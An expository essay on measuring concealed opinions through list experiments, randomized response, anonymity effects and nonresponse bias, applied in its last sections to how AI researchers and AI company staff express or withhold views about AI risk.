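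In the London survey, a nearly correct total hid such errors. The list gave an estimate of 14% nonvoters, close to the true 13%, while the direct question gave 11%. But almost half of the people counted as nonvoters under the list method had voted. They offset the real nonvoters that the list missed, and it missed more of them than the direct question did.

These surveys also test the method behind the pooled averages, because they let us compare the true bias with the gap between the direct and list estimates. In Uganda, the true bias was −34 points, but the gap was only −11. In New Zealand, the true bias was less than 2 points and the gap was about 6. In London, the figures were about 2 and 4. The method therefore missed two-thirds of the bias in Uganda and exaggerated it in the other two surveys, though chance could explain some of these differences because the list estimates are imprecise.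 If this pattern is general, the average of 3.5 points may be too low for serious offences and too high for minor embarrassments, but three surveys aren't enough to correct an average from 196 experiments.

### How much of the gap comes from careless answers?

The mistakes in the turnout surveys seem to come largely from people who didn't engage with the question. Voters have no reason to hide that they voted, so when a list counts 7% or 8% of them as nonvoters, the error must have another cause. Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that between 7% and 14% of respondents answered the lists carelessly or got confused. Earlier simulations found that such errors did little damage, but they used a rate of 3%.

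In London, Kuhn and Vivyan also looked for careless respondents directly. They timed people's answers to the list question and asked them to recall the first and last items. About 12% both failed the memory test and were among the fastest quarter. The list was far less accurate for this group than for the other respondents, for whom it was almost as accurate as the direct question.

Careless answers can distort a list estimate more when the longer list is harder to answer, because more people may then answer it at random. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (An and Liu 2020) derives the effect of random answers being more common in one group than in the other. Suppose that 10% of people hold a sensitive view, there are four harmless items, and people in the control group report 1.5 of them on average. If 5% of the control group and 10% of the group with the longer list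 answer at random, the list estimate will be almost 17%. If 10% of both groups answer at random, it will be 14%.

An and Liu also tested the assumptions behind list experiments in five published articles and rejected them for most of the applications. Their test assumes that people who misreport choose every possible number equally often, so a rejection could mean either that these people prefer certain numbers, such as those in the middle, or that something else went wrong.

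Other researchers have looked for false positives by asking about things that almost nobody has done. One list experiment implied that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore. Wolter and Diekmann, who cite that result, found that their own lists passed five of six such tests. Giving respondents an introduction to the format and a trial question may have helped. Still, researchers can't assume that a particular list is free of false positives. Markhof and colleagues report that the usual checks didn't reliably catch the errors in Uganda, and that making the questions even slightly more complex produced many more mistakes.

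Researchers still disagree about the crosswise model, where careless answers inflate estimates of rare traits. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) argue in *More than random responding* that random answers can't explain all of its higher estimates. Höglinger and Jann's results for the prediction game are compatible with that. In that game, the crosswise model appears to have reduced false denials from 90% with direct questions to 72%, but raised false positives from zero to 11%. Because innocent players far outnumbered cheats, it classified 73% of people correctly overall, compared with 79% for direct questions.

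### Can extra privacy make people more suspicious?

Randomized response can also fail because innocent people don't want to say yes. The coin version requires many of them to say it, and some refuse because it looks like a confession.

*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) describes nine experiments on randomized response. The technique often gave lower estimates than direct questions, and some of its estimates were negative. In one experiment, about 23% of people had lied about their location. Direct questions gave an estimate of 19%, while randomized response gave −26%.

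A negative share is impossible, but the arithmetic can produce one. With a fair coin, the estimated share is twice the proportion of yes answers, minus one. If only 37% say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.37 − 1 = −26%. Good Authority describes a similar result from a survey of firms in Bangladesh. On several questions, including one about cheating on taxes, well under half of the firms said yes, although the coin should have made at least half do so.

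John and colleagues traced the problem to respondents' fear that others would misinterpret an innocent answer. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or was merely described that way, and it shrank when the researchers changed the procedure to reduce this fear. Careless answers alone wouldn't explain that pattern, since a coin flip should confuse people just as much when the question is about something desirable.

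The unusual procedure may also alert people to a danger they hadn't considered. People who see a researcher work hard to protect their answers may reasonably wonder who else would want them. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an online study in which fewer than 23% of people trusted randomized response to keep them completely anonymous, though more than 79% said they understood the instructions. They suggest that lists and emphatic promises of anonymity could also alarm people, but the experimental evidence for this effect comes mostly from randomized response.

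Randomized response sometimes helps. In the study of social security fraud, between 43% and 49% of known fraudsters admitted it under two versions of the technique, compared with 25% in an ordinary interview. These people risked losing money or facing prosecution, so they had more to gain from protection than someone who had told a trivial lie in an online survey. But even with the technique, about half denied the fraud. And because everyone in the sample was guilty, the study can't show how many innocent people the technique would have wrongly counted as fraudsters.

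Leaving out the interviewer is a simpler way to give people privacy because they don't have to learn a new procedure. During Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web survey. False claims of voting made up 4.2% of answers by telephone and 2.8% online. Höglinger and Jann describe an American study of university graduates that also found people concealed poor grades most often when they spoke to an interviewer. Many still concealed them online, so privacy from an interviewer removes only part of the bias.

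### How far do these results apply to opinions?

Almost all of these studies concern behaviour. Bursztyn and colleagues note that researchers have found signs of bias in answers about racial attitudes and immigration, but there are no records of individuals' sincere opinions to check those answers against, so the averages for attitudes in the pooled list experiments remain largely unvalidated.

The denial rates for crime are probably a poor guide to most opinions. A firm that admits to tax evasion may fear a fine, and a fraudster may fear prison. Holding an unpopular view seldom carries such a penalty in a democracy, although somebody could lose a job or a friend over it. Failing to vote may be a closer comparison, since it is legal but mildly embarrassing. Between 26% and 29% of nonvoters in the three sets of election surveys still denied it, so we should be wary of assuming that nearly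 everyone is candid about a view just because it is legal.

People could conceal opinions more or less often than they conceal how they voted. Someone with a vague opinion can give the acceptable answer without feeling dishonest, while someone with a strong conviction may want to express it. We can't tell from records of behaviour which of these is more common.

The errors in the list format apply more easily to questions about beliefs, because a respondent who picks a number without reading the list will do so whether the list is about taxes or beliefs. When a list gives a higher estimate of an unpopular opinion than a direct question does, some of the difference may therefore be false positives. When the two estimates are the same, people may still be hiding the opinion in both formats, as most Ugandan evaders did with their evasion.

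A secret ballot is the closest thing to a true record of opinion. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure, then compared the survey estimates with the official result. The direct question understated votes against the measure. The indirect questions came closer, with randomized response among the best. Indirect questions did much better here than in the studies from Uganda, London or New Zealand, and people in a conservative state might well hide their views on abortion.

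But the official result gives only a total, so we can't tell from it whether the indirect estimates rose because more opponents admitted how they had voted or because some supporters gave careless answers. The people who took the survey may also have voted differently from those who didn't, and that difference can be far larger than the bias from lying. In New Zealand, the direct question put nonvoting 15.8 points below the official figure. The electoral rolls showed that false answers accounted for only about 1.5 of those points, and most of the rest arose because so few nonvoters had taken part in the survey.

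## Do survey results tell us what people hide in public?

Survey results can't tell us by themselves how much people hide in public. The pooled averages come from comparing two kinds of survey answer, so they measure what people hide from pollsters. An AI researcher who admits to serious worry in an anonymous survey but never mentions it at work adds nothing to sensitivity bias, even if the silence misleads every colleague. Experiments show that students state different opinions when others may see their answers, and psychology professors report keeping some beliefs to themselves. A survey bias of a few percentage points is therefore compatible with widespread silence in public.

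### Three gaps between belief and public speech

Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 employees disagree with its official view on some question. In an anonymous survey, 18 of them say so. In a survey that records names, 14 do, and at a staff meeting only three speak up. Between private belief and the meeting, 17 dissenters have disappeared, in three steps:

- The anonymous gap is the difference between what people believe and what they say in an anonymous survey, here −2 points.
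- The identification gap is the difference between anonymous answers and answers that someone can connect with a person, here −4 points.
- The public gap is the difference between identified survey answers and public statements, here −11 points.

Let π be the share who hold the view, as before, and let a, d and p be the shares who express it anonymously, under their names and in public. The whole distance from belief to public speech is then

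p − π = (a − π) + (d − a) + (p − d)

A perfect list experiment would put dissent in this company at 20%. If researchers compared that with an anonymous direct question, they would find a bias of −2 points, the anonymous gap. If the direct question also recorded names, they would find −6 points, which also includes the identification gap. Neither comparison can show what happens at the staff meeting, because nobody makes a public statement in either format.

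Blair and colleagues pooled experiments from both interviewer-led and online surveys. Their average for vote buying includes whatever people hid from an interviewer, while their averages for prejudice come mostly from online surveys and so include little of the identification gap.

People also stay silent in public for reasons other than fear. Everyone who takes a survey is asked the question, but at a meeting people may say nothing because nobody asks them, because the subject isn't part of their job, or because they have nothing to add. So the number of people who speak up is a poor guide to how many are afraid to. Experiments can avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question and varying only who might see the answer. But as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, worries about self-image can bias even the private answers.

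### How much does anonymity change survey answers?

Most evidence on the identification gap concerns survey mode, meaning whether people answer on paper, on a computer or to an interviewer. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) pooled 460 comparisons between paper and computer questionnaires, from 48 samples with about 125,000 participants. The questions covered drug use, sex, crime and being a victim of abuse. People reported these things 1.19 times as often on a computer, so if 10% admit to a behaviour on paper, about 12% would admit to it on a computer.

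The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. It was 1.14 for crime and 1.07 for victimisation, but neither is statistically significant. Gnambs and Kaspar also ranked 15 behaviours by sensitivity, based on how many American teenagers skipped each question relative to how many said yes. In the American studies, the ratio rose by about 2% with each rank, so it was roughly a third higher for the most sensitive behaviour than for the least.

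These figures probably understate the effect of being identifiable, because Gnambs and Kaspar left out any study that linked answers to named people. All the participants were supposed to be anonymous, and answering on a computer may only have made the anonymity feel more real. Most participants were teenagers or young adults, and the surveys date from 1991 to 2010, when computers were less familiar.

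The advantage of computers doesn't seem to extend to milder questions. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* reports three meta-analyses of personality, mental health and social desirability questionnaires, and found almost no difference between computer and paper, with an average effect of 0.01. Similarly, *Confidentiality assurances and response*, which pools experiments, found that stronger promises of confidentiality don't improve responses in general but help a little when the questions are sensitive.

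Removing the interviewer may matter more than replacing paper with a screen. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an earlier review of seven studies in which people reported illegal drug use a median of 1.3 times as often when they filled in the questionnaire themselves as when an interviewer asked the questions. *Ulike innsamlingsmåter i Velgerundersøkelsen 2019* (Kleven and Bergseteren, 2023) analyses the Norwegian election experiment, in which false claims of voting made up 4.2% of answers by telephone and 2.8% on the web. Among people who hadn't voted, about 18% of those surveyed by telephone and 13% of those surveyed on the web said they had.

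That difference is uncertain. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Kleven and Bergseteren estimate that the odds that a nonvoter admitted not voting were 39% lower by telephone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% lower to 3% higher. The interviewer made little difference to which party people said they had voted for, with the parties' shares differing by an average of 0.4 percentage points between the two modes.

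Answers to opinion questions differed much more between telephone and web. 48% of people expressed high trust in their municipal council by telephone, compared with 35% on the web. The share who said they felt a very strong attachment to Norway was about 18 points higher by telephone. Both gaps are larger than most of the pooled averages for sensitivity bias, although neither question seems especially sensitive.

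Some of the difference may have nothing to do with honesty. Kleven and Bergseteren note that people on the telephone tend to choose the last option they hear, which for the attachment question was the strongest one. This explains the trust results less well, because the extra telephone answers were concentrated at 7 and 8 on a scale that ended at 10. Web and telephone respondents may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and almost 10% of web respondents gave no usable answer about trust, compared with 3.5% by telephone.

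The web respondents weren't anonymous either, since Statistics Norway ran the survey and knew who they were. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of having a person on the line, which is one part of the identification gap. The results on trust are more relevant to views on AI risk than those on voting, because they suggest that a listener can change stated opinions considerably more than reports of fact.

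### What happens when other people can see the answer?

The economist Luca Braghieri tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara (*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, 2021). The students rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements on subjects including the removal of Confederate statues, preferred pronouns and reparations for slavery. Braghieri promised one group complete anonymity. He made no such promise to the other group, and hints in the survey suggested that other participants might see their answers and names.

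Answers in the public group were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that students considered more acceptable on campus. If opinions follow a bell curve and everybody shifts by the same amount, a view that 50% of students express in private would be expressed by about 41% in public, and a view that 10% express in private would be expressed by about 6%. These shifts are about as large as the average biases in the list experiments, although this experiment measures something else.

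Moderate and conservative students changed their answers significantly more than liberal students did. The gap between the two groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so someone who took the public answers literally would think that students agreed more than they did.

Public statements can be untrue without misleading anyone. If every student added two points to their private answer, a listener who knew this could subtract two points to recover it. But if only conservatives add two points, the listener can't tell whether a public answer of 8 comes from a liberal who means it or a conservative whose private answer is 6. This is why Braghieri's model, in which people weigh the downside of lying against the esteem it gains them, predicts that public answers lose information when some people care much more than others about their image.

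Braghieri measured the loss with mutual information, a quantity that describes how much one thing reveals about another:

I(S; T) = H(T) − H(T | S)

Mutual information measures how much a student's statements S reveal about some trait T of the student, such as a demographic characteristic. It equals H(T) − H(T | S), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the trait and H(T | S) is the uncertainty that remains after hearing the statements, so it is zero if the statements reveal nothing. The mutual information was 25% to 50% lower for public answers than for private ones.

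The published version, Braghieri (2024), has the same main conclusions. *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Orlando's summary from Braghieri's university, reports that the study now covers a second campus, in San Diego, and puts the loss of information at 30% to 50%.

Other students couldn't fully correct for the distortion. In the 2021 version, a separate group saw the public answers and received rewards for guessing the private ones accurately. They guessed the average shift fairly well, but most didn't realise that who shifted depended mainly on political ideology. Many wrongly expected white and male students to change their answers most. These students knew they were comparing public answers with private ones, but according to Orlando, students in the published study tended to take public statements as sincere unless the researchers drew attention to social pressure. People in a profession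 may therefore also misjudge what their colleagues think.

The experiment probably understates the gap between what people say in public and in private in ordinary life. Students saw only hints that some other participants might learn their answers, which is much milder than speaking at a meeting or publishing under one's name. They also had to choose a number, so they couldn't stay silent as people in a discussion can. But Braghieri chose some of the most contested subjects on American campuses, and the pressure to conform may be weaker on a technical question.

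Braghieri summarises two studies by Bursztyn and colleagues of how such pressure can change. In Saudi Arabia, young men underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. After researchers told some married men the true level of support, those men became more willing to let their wives take jobs. In the United States, Donald Trump's rise and election victory in 2016 increased the share of people willing to express anti-immigration views publicly. The researchers think the election revealed how common those views already were. In both cases, what people did or said depended partly on what they thought others believed, so public behaviour could change quickly even if private opinions didn't.

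### What do academics keep to themselves?

For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 scholars to find out which research conclusions psychologists considered taboo, and chose ten. One was that gender bias is not the main reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering, and another was that academia discriminates against Black people. The researchers then asked 470 psychology professors, in an anonymous survey, how confident they were that each conclusion was true or false, and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs in a professional setting, such as a conference.

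For every conclusion, some professors were completely certain it was true and others completely certain it was false. Professors who were more confident in the taboo conclusions reported more self-censorship. Someone who judged professors' opinions from conference discussions would therefore tend to underestimate support for those conclusions.

Almost all the professors worried about social sanctions if they said what they believed. Tenured professors, though very hard to dismiss, reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones and as much fear of consequences, including being fired. Yet most professors opposed punishing colleagues for their conclusions and felt contempt for people who petition to retract papers on moral grounds.

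One explanation is that professors overestimate how hostile their colleagues are, as the Saudi men underestimated support for women's work. Another is that a hostile minority is enough to keep them quiet. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which 4% to 11% of American faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research. Between 6% and 36% supported milder punishments, such as condemnation or an investigation, for peers who make controversial claims. If only 6% of colleagues would act, a department of 100 would still have six such people, and one formal complaint can cause a professor a great deal of trouble.

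The survey has two important limits. Clark and colleagues asked professors how reluctant they would be to speak but didn't observe what they said at conferences, so some professors may have overstated or understated their reluctance. Only about one in ten of the 4,603 professors they invited took part. The respondents closely resembled the profession in academic position, age, gender and politics, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that professors who censor themselves may have avoided the survey.

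### Why are small professions different?

The pooled list experiments mostly concern voters and other members of the general public. A person who answers a national poll is drawn from a population of millions, and the interviewer is usually a stranger. In a survey of one company or research field, respondents may worry that somebody they know will recognise their answers.

This worry is often reasonable. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a calculation that postcode, gender and date of birth together are enough to identify 87% of Americans. In a small group, much vaguer details will do. Suppose that a company has 300 employees and a survey asks for their department (ten options), seniority (five) and gender (two). That makes k = 100 combinations. If employees are spread across them at random, the chance that nobody else shares a particular person's combination is

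(1 − 1/k)^299

which is about 5%. If the survey also asks for one of five age bands, there are 500 combinations and the chance rises to 55%. A manager with a staff list could then work out who gave more than half of the answers, even though nobody had written down a name. Real employees aren't spread so evenly, so people in unusual positions, such as the only senior woman in a department, are easier still to identify.

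The social referent also changes, from a stranger to a coworker or an employer. An employer can meet all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions for bias, since it may have commissioned the survey, may be able to trace the answers, has a known position and controls the respondent's pay. A stranger on the telephone can cause little more than embarrassment. This difference may help explain why list experiments suggested so much hidden misconduct among auctioneers, though those estimates are uncertain too.

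Evidence from the military suggests that the identification gap can be very large when the employer asks the question. Sogolytics, which sells survey software, quotes a study in which soldiers returning from combat reported mental health problems two to four times as often in an anonymous survey as in the routine assessment after their deployment. The company has an interest in promoting anonymous surveys, and mental health differs from professional opinion. But the ratio is far higher than the 1.19 that Gnambs and Kaspar found for computers, perhaps because soldiers expected the routine assessment to affect their careers.

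A list experiment is little help in such a small group. With 300 respondents, its standard error would be about 10.6 points by Blair and colleagues' formula, so it could hardly distinguish a large bias from none. For a small profession, a direct question in a well-protected anonymous survey is usually better.

Researchers can protect respondents by asking for fewer personal details, but that limits what they can learn. Clark and colleagues collected details such as age and politics, and promised to delete them, along with all written comments, before sharing the data. As a result, other researchers can't repeat the analyses that depend on those details.

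### How can a small survey bias coexist with public silence?

A simple calculation shows how differently surveys and public debate can represent the same opinions. Suppose that a share π of a profession holds an unpopular view. If a share s₁ of those people speak publicly about the subject, and a share s₀ of everyone else does, the unpopular view makes up

πs₁ / [πs₁ + (1 − π)s₀]

of the public voices. Take a profession of 1,000 people in which 30% hold the view. If 20% of them speak, and 50% of the others do, the public hears 60 people for the view and 350 against it. Nobody has lied, but the view seems to have about 15% support, and 240 of the 300 people who hold it have said nothing.

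Suppose that everyone in the same profession answers an anonymous survey with a bias of −3.5 points, the pooled average for underreporting. The survey would put support at 26.5%, missing 35 of the 300 people who hold the view, while public debate misses 240. These rates of speaking are invented, and the true ones are rarely known, but the example only requires people to be more willing to tick a box in private than to speak in front of colleagues.

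The survey would be less accurate if people who hold the view were also less willing to take part, so the low response rate in the professors' survey matters.

Anonymous surveys are therefore most useful where people say little in public, because they can reveal views that public debate leaves out. Publishing the results may also make it easier for people to speak, as the Saudi experiment suggests. Even an imperfect survey can improve on public impressions. In the profession of 1,000, more than half of the people who hold the unpopular view would have to deny it in the survey before the survey gave as inaccurate a picture as public debate.

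## What evidence is there of concealed views about AI risk?

There is very little direct evidence on how many people conceal their views about AI risk. Searches in December 2026 found no list experiment, randomized response study or other indirect question about such views among the public, AI researchers or AI company staff. *Hidden Topics* (2026) reports the only list experiment on AI beliefs that they found, and it questioned language models instead of people. Ordinary surveys, open letters and public statements show that many people express alarm or scepticism openly and that some company employees won't attach their names to their concerns, but they can't show how many people say nothing to anyone.

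Many Americans openly express alarm about AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that, a year later, 64% of Americans told another pollster that AI was developing too fast. People probably don't feel much shame about a view that most of their neighbours also express, so there is little reason to expect much hidden public alarm. Some people may even exaggerate their worry because it has become the normal thing to say. No one has tested either possibility with an indirect question.

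### Do people hide their own use of AI?

The closest studies of concealment are about behaviour, namely whether students use AI. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. Psychologists call asking about peers indirect questioning, and it relies on the idea that people who won't admit to something may still reveal how common it is when they describe others.

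The students put their peers' use about 30 points above their own. Kale thinks that many were ashamed to admit using AI, but as KQED points out, the gap could also mean that students overestimate how much their peers use it, or both. If r is the share who say they use AI, π the true share and q the share they attribute to their peers, then

q − r = (π − r) + (q − π)

Suppose that 60% of students say they use AI, and that students think 90% of their peers do. The gap could come from hidden use or from misjudging other people, and the survey result would be the same either way. If 90% really use AI, a third of the users denied it. If 60% do, nobody lied, and students overestimated how many of their peers use it.

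Other studies suggest that both things happen. *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024) surveyed 148 students in a programming course that allowed language models. They thought their peers used the models significantly more than those peers reported. Because these students had less reason than most to hide their use, the gap looks more like overestimation. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students at an elite college guessed that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 61.6% said they used it at least occasionally. That gap is small, though it would be larger if the second figure also counted only regular users.

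There is also evidence that students conceal cheating with AI. The Cheat Sheet's *Research* describes a study of nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam, in which Nguyen and Goto used a survey method meant to reduce social desirability bias. Their estimate of cheating with AI was almost three times what students admitted. Careless answers can inflate such ratios when few people admit to the behaviour, so the true ratio may be smaller.

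*Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom said they hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. Some closed tabs or dimmed their screens when others came near. Because they told the interviewers about it, their behaviour is an example of the public gap and would add nothing to the bias in a survey.

Asking AI scientists how worried their colleagues secretly are, as the peer method would, would produce answers just as ambiguous as the students' were. They might be worse, because students can sometimes see AI use on a classmate's open laptop, while scientists can only guess at their colleagues' private worries.

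### Why do surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree?

Surveys of AI researchers have produced very different headlines about existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity. This variation comes mostly from differences in the questions asked, rather than from researchers hiding their views.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3.4% of the 3,718 people who answered named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

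The organisation AI Impacts asks for probabilities instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, its latest with published results. One question was about the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but its results don't seem to be out yet.

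The third survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), is much smaller. Field wrote to 1,090 people and got 111 replies, two-thirds of them from academic researchers. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
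| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% name existential risk |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Balance of AI's risks and benefits | 9% say the risks are greater |
| Field, 2025 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77–78% agree |
| Field, 2025 | Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? | 43% agree |

One person could honestly give answers that fit all of these results. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction, and is nearly certain that it will spread misinformation, might name misinformation as her main worry, say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and still think that researchers ought to take catastrophe seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues' 3.4% includes only those who put existential risk first, not everyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility.

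Even that share depends on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). A single answer could fall into as many as three categories, so all five categories together cover at most 12% of answers, which would be slightly more than malicious use. A reader who thinks "we don't know whether these systems share our interests" is a worry about existential risk would get a higher figure than one who counts only explicit mentions of catastrophe.

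Field's results show that answers can look contradictory even within one survey. If 77% agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agree that the risks are overstated, at least 20% agree with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that activists exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still work on it. "Catastrophic" also covers more than extinction, so a person worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks could agree with the first statement and put the chance of extinction near zero.

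The two large surveys also reflect a disagreement about method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty behind a number. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable but thinks they are useful because they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. An open question like O'Donovan and colleagues' avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, while a direct question makes sure they consider it. To look for hidden alarm, we would want to ask both kinds, because someone who doesn't bring up a worry unprompted hasn't necessarily concealed it.

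Newer results look more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Tech Brew (2025) published figures, apparently from O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, in which four in ten respondents said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. Researchers may have become more worried since 2024, or more willing to say so. Different samples and wording could also explain the difference, since someone can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting to slow it down.

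### Could nonresponse matter more than concealment?

Most people invited to these surveys don't respond. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how worried researchers are, even if every answer is honest.

Suppose that 1,000 researchers get an invitation and 182 of them are worried. A third of the worried ones reply, but only 11% of the others do. The survey gets about 60 replies from worried people and 90 from everyone else, and it reports that 40% are worried. The true share is 18%. In general, if R is the reported share and worried people are k times as likely to reply, the true share is

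π = R / [R + k(1 − R)]

With R = 0.4 and k = 3, this is 0.4 / 2.2, or 18%. The error is 22 points, about six times the average underreporting in the pooled list experiments.

This example is based on one by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in a January 2024 discussion of the AI Impacts results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, and another commenter suspected that nonresponse had inflated this share. Christiano thought a threefold difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers was implausibly large. The biggest differences between types of researcher were around 1.5 to 1. If response rates differed that much by opinion, the true share could be 31%, or 50% if the unworried were more likely to respond. Even a shift of 9 or 10 percentage points is larger than the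 typical sensitivity bias.

AI Impacts has better evidence on nonresponse than most surveys do. About 15% of the researchers it contacted took part in its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts paid participants. Around 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

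The most convincing check uses a question about how much thought people had given to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who said "a little" or "very little" gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer or boycott a survey because of strong feelings about it. The check doesn't rule out every kind of selection, but it makes it hard to believe that a few committed worriers produced the 5%.

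Some sceptics did refuse to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed a "doomer" perspective. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents refuse because of their opinions. If that is right, none of those people is worried, and all other nonrespondents resemble the people who replied, the 40% would fall only to about 37%. Nonresponse would change the result a great deal only if opinion affected thousands of people's decisions to reply, so a few prominent refusals are weak evidence of a large bias.

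O'Donovan and colleagues' survey has a lower response rate. They report 7.6%, which counts everybody who started the survey, but about 5.3% of the people they emailed completed it, and the analysis covers 4.3%. They expect some self-selection but didn't measure it. Self-selection can't have changed their headline figure, the 3.4% who put existential risk first, by very many percentage points. If those people were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be 1.2%, and if they were a third as likely, it would be 9.6%. The same bias could shift a figure near the middle of the scale, such as AI Impacts' 40%, by many more points.

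A public event about AI risk at Harvard University provides an extreme case of self-selection. The organisers asked the audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several possible reasons, including a change in the wording and more than two years of AI progress. Much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event, and it is too large to be explained by any plausible amount of lying to pollsters.

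### What do anonymous signatures on open letters show?

Open letters are the best available evidence of reluctance to speak among AI company staff, because several have let employees sign anonymously. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for a right to warn the public about risks. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In an early count, about half of the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" (2026), a letter by Google and OpenAI employees about military and surveillance uses of AI, were anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about slowing automated AI research, had 1,134 signers on its first day, 267 of them anonymous.

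Such signatures show that some company employees hold a view they don't want to express under their own names, which is evidence of an identification gap among staff. At least 267 people were in that position in July 2026.

The anonymous share of signatures doesn't measure the share of staff who hide their views, however. Two companies with 1,000 employees each could both have 60 people sign a letter by name and 20 sign anonymously, so that a quarter of the signatures are anonymous. At the first company, those 80 might be the only people who agree with the letter. At the second, another 320 might agree but not sign because they were afraid or busy, or never saw it. An outsider couldn't tell the companies apart from the signatures.

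People who are very frightened may not sign at all, because organisers have to check that an anonymous signer works where they claim to, so the signer must trust someone with the secret. Some who do sign may withhold their names for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as avoiding abuse on social media.

The drop in the share of anonymous signers, from 46% in 2024 to 24% in July 2026, also doesn't show that staff had become braver. The 2024 signers were criticising their own employers' treatment of people who speak out. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed by name, so their employees had little to fear from doing the same.

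Even so, 267 people still signed the July letter anonymously. Perhaps they doubted that their managers' approval would last, or worked for companies whose leaders hadn't signed. We can't tell which from the count. It also doesn't cover the many employees who didn't sign, some of whom must have disagreed with the letter and may have found it awkward to say so once senior colleagues had signed it.

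A confidential survey of a whole company's staff would be much more informative, because everyone would be asked the same question. I found no published results from such a survey on AI risk. Companies may have run them internally and would have obvious reasons to keep the answers private.

### What can public statements and dismissals tell us?

SmarterArticles reports that on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he and others there earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, fairly objects that such forecasts have no data behind them, but Hubinger's willingness to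 state his number is what matters here.

Others followed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

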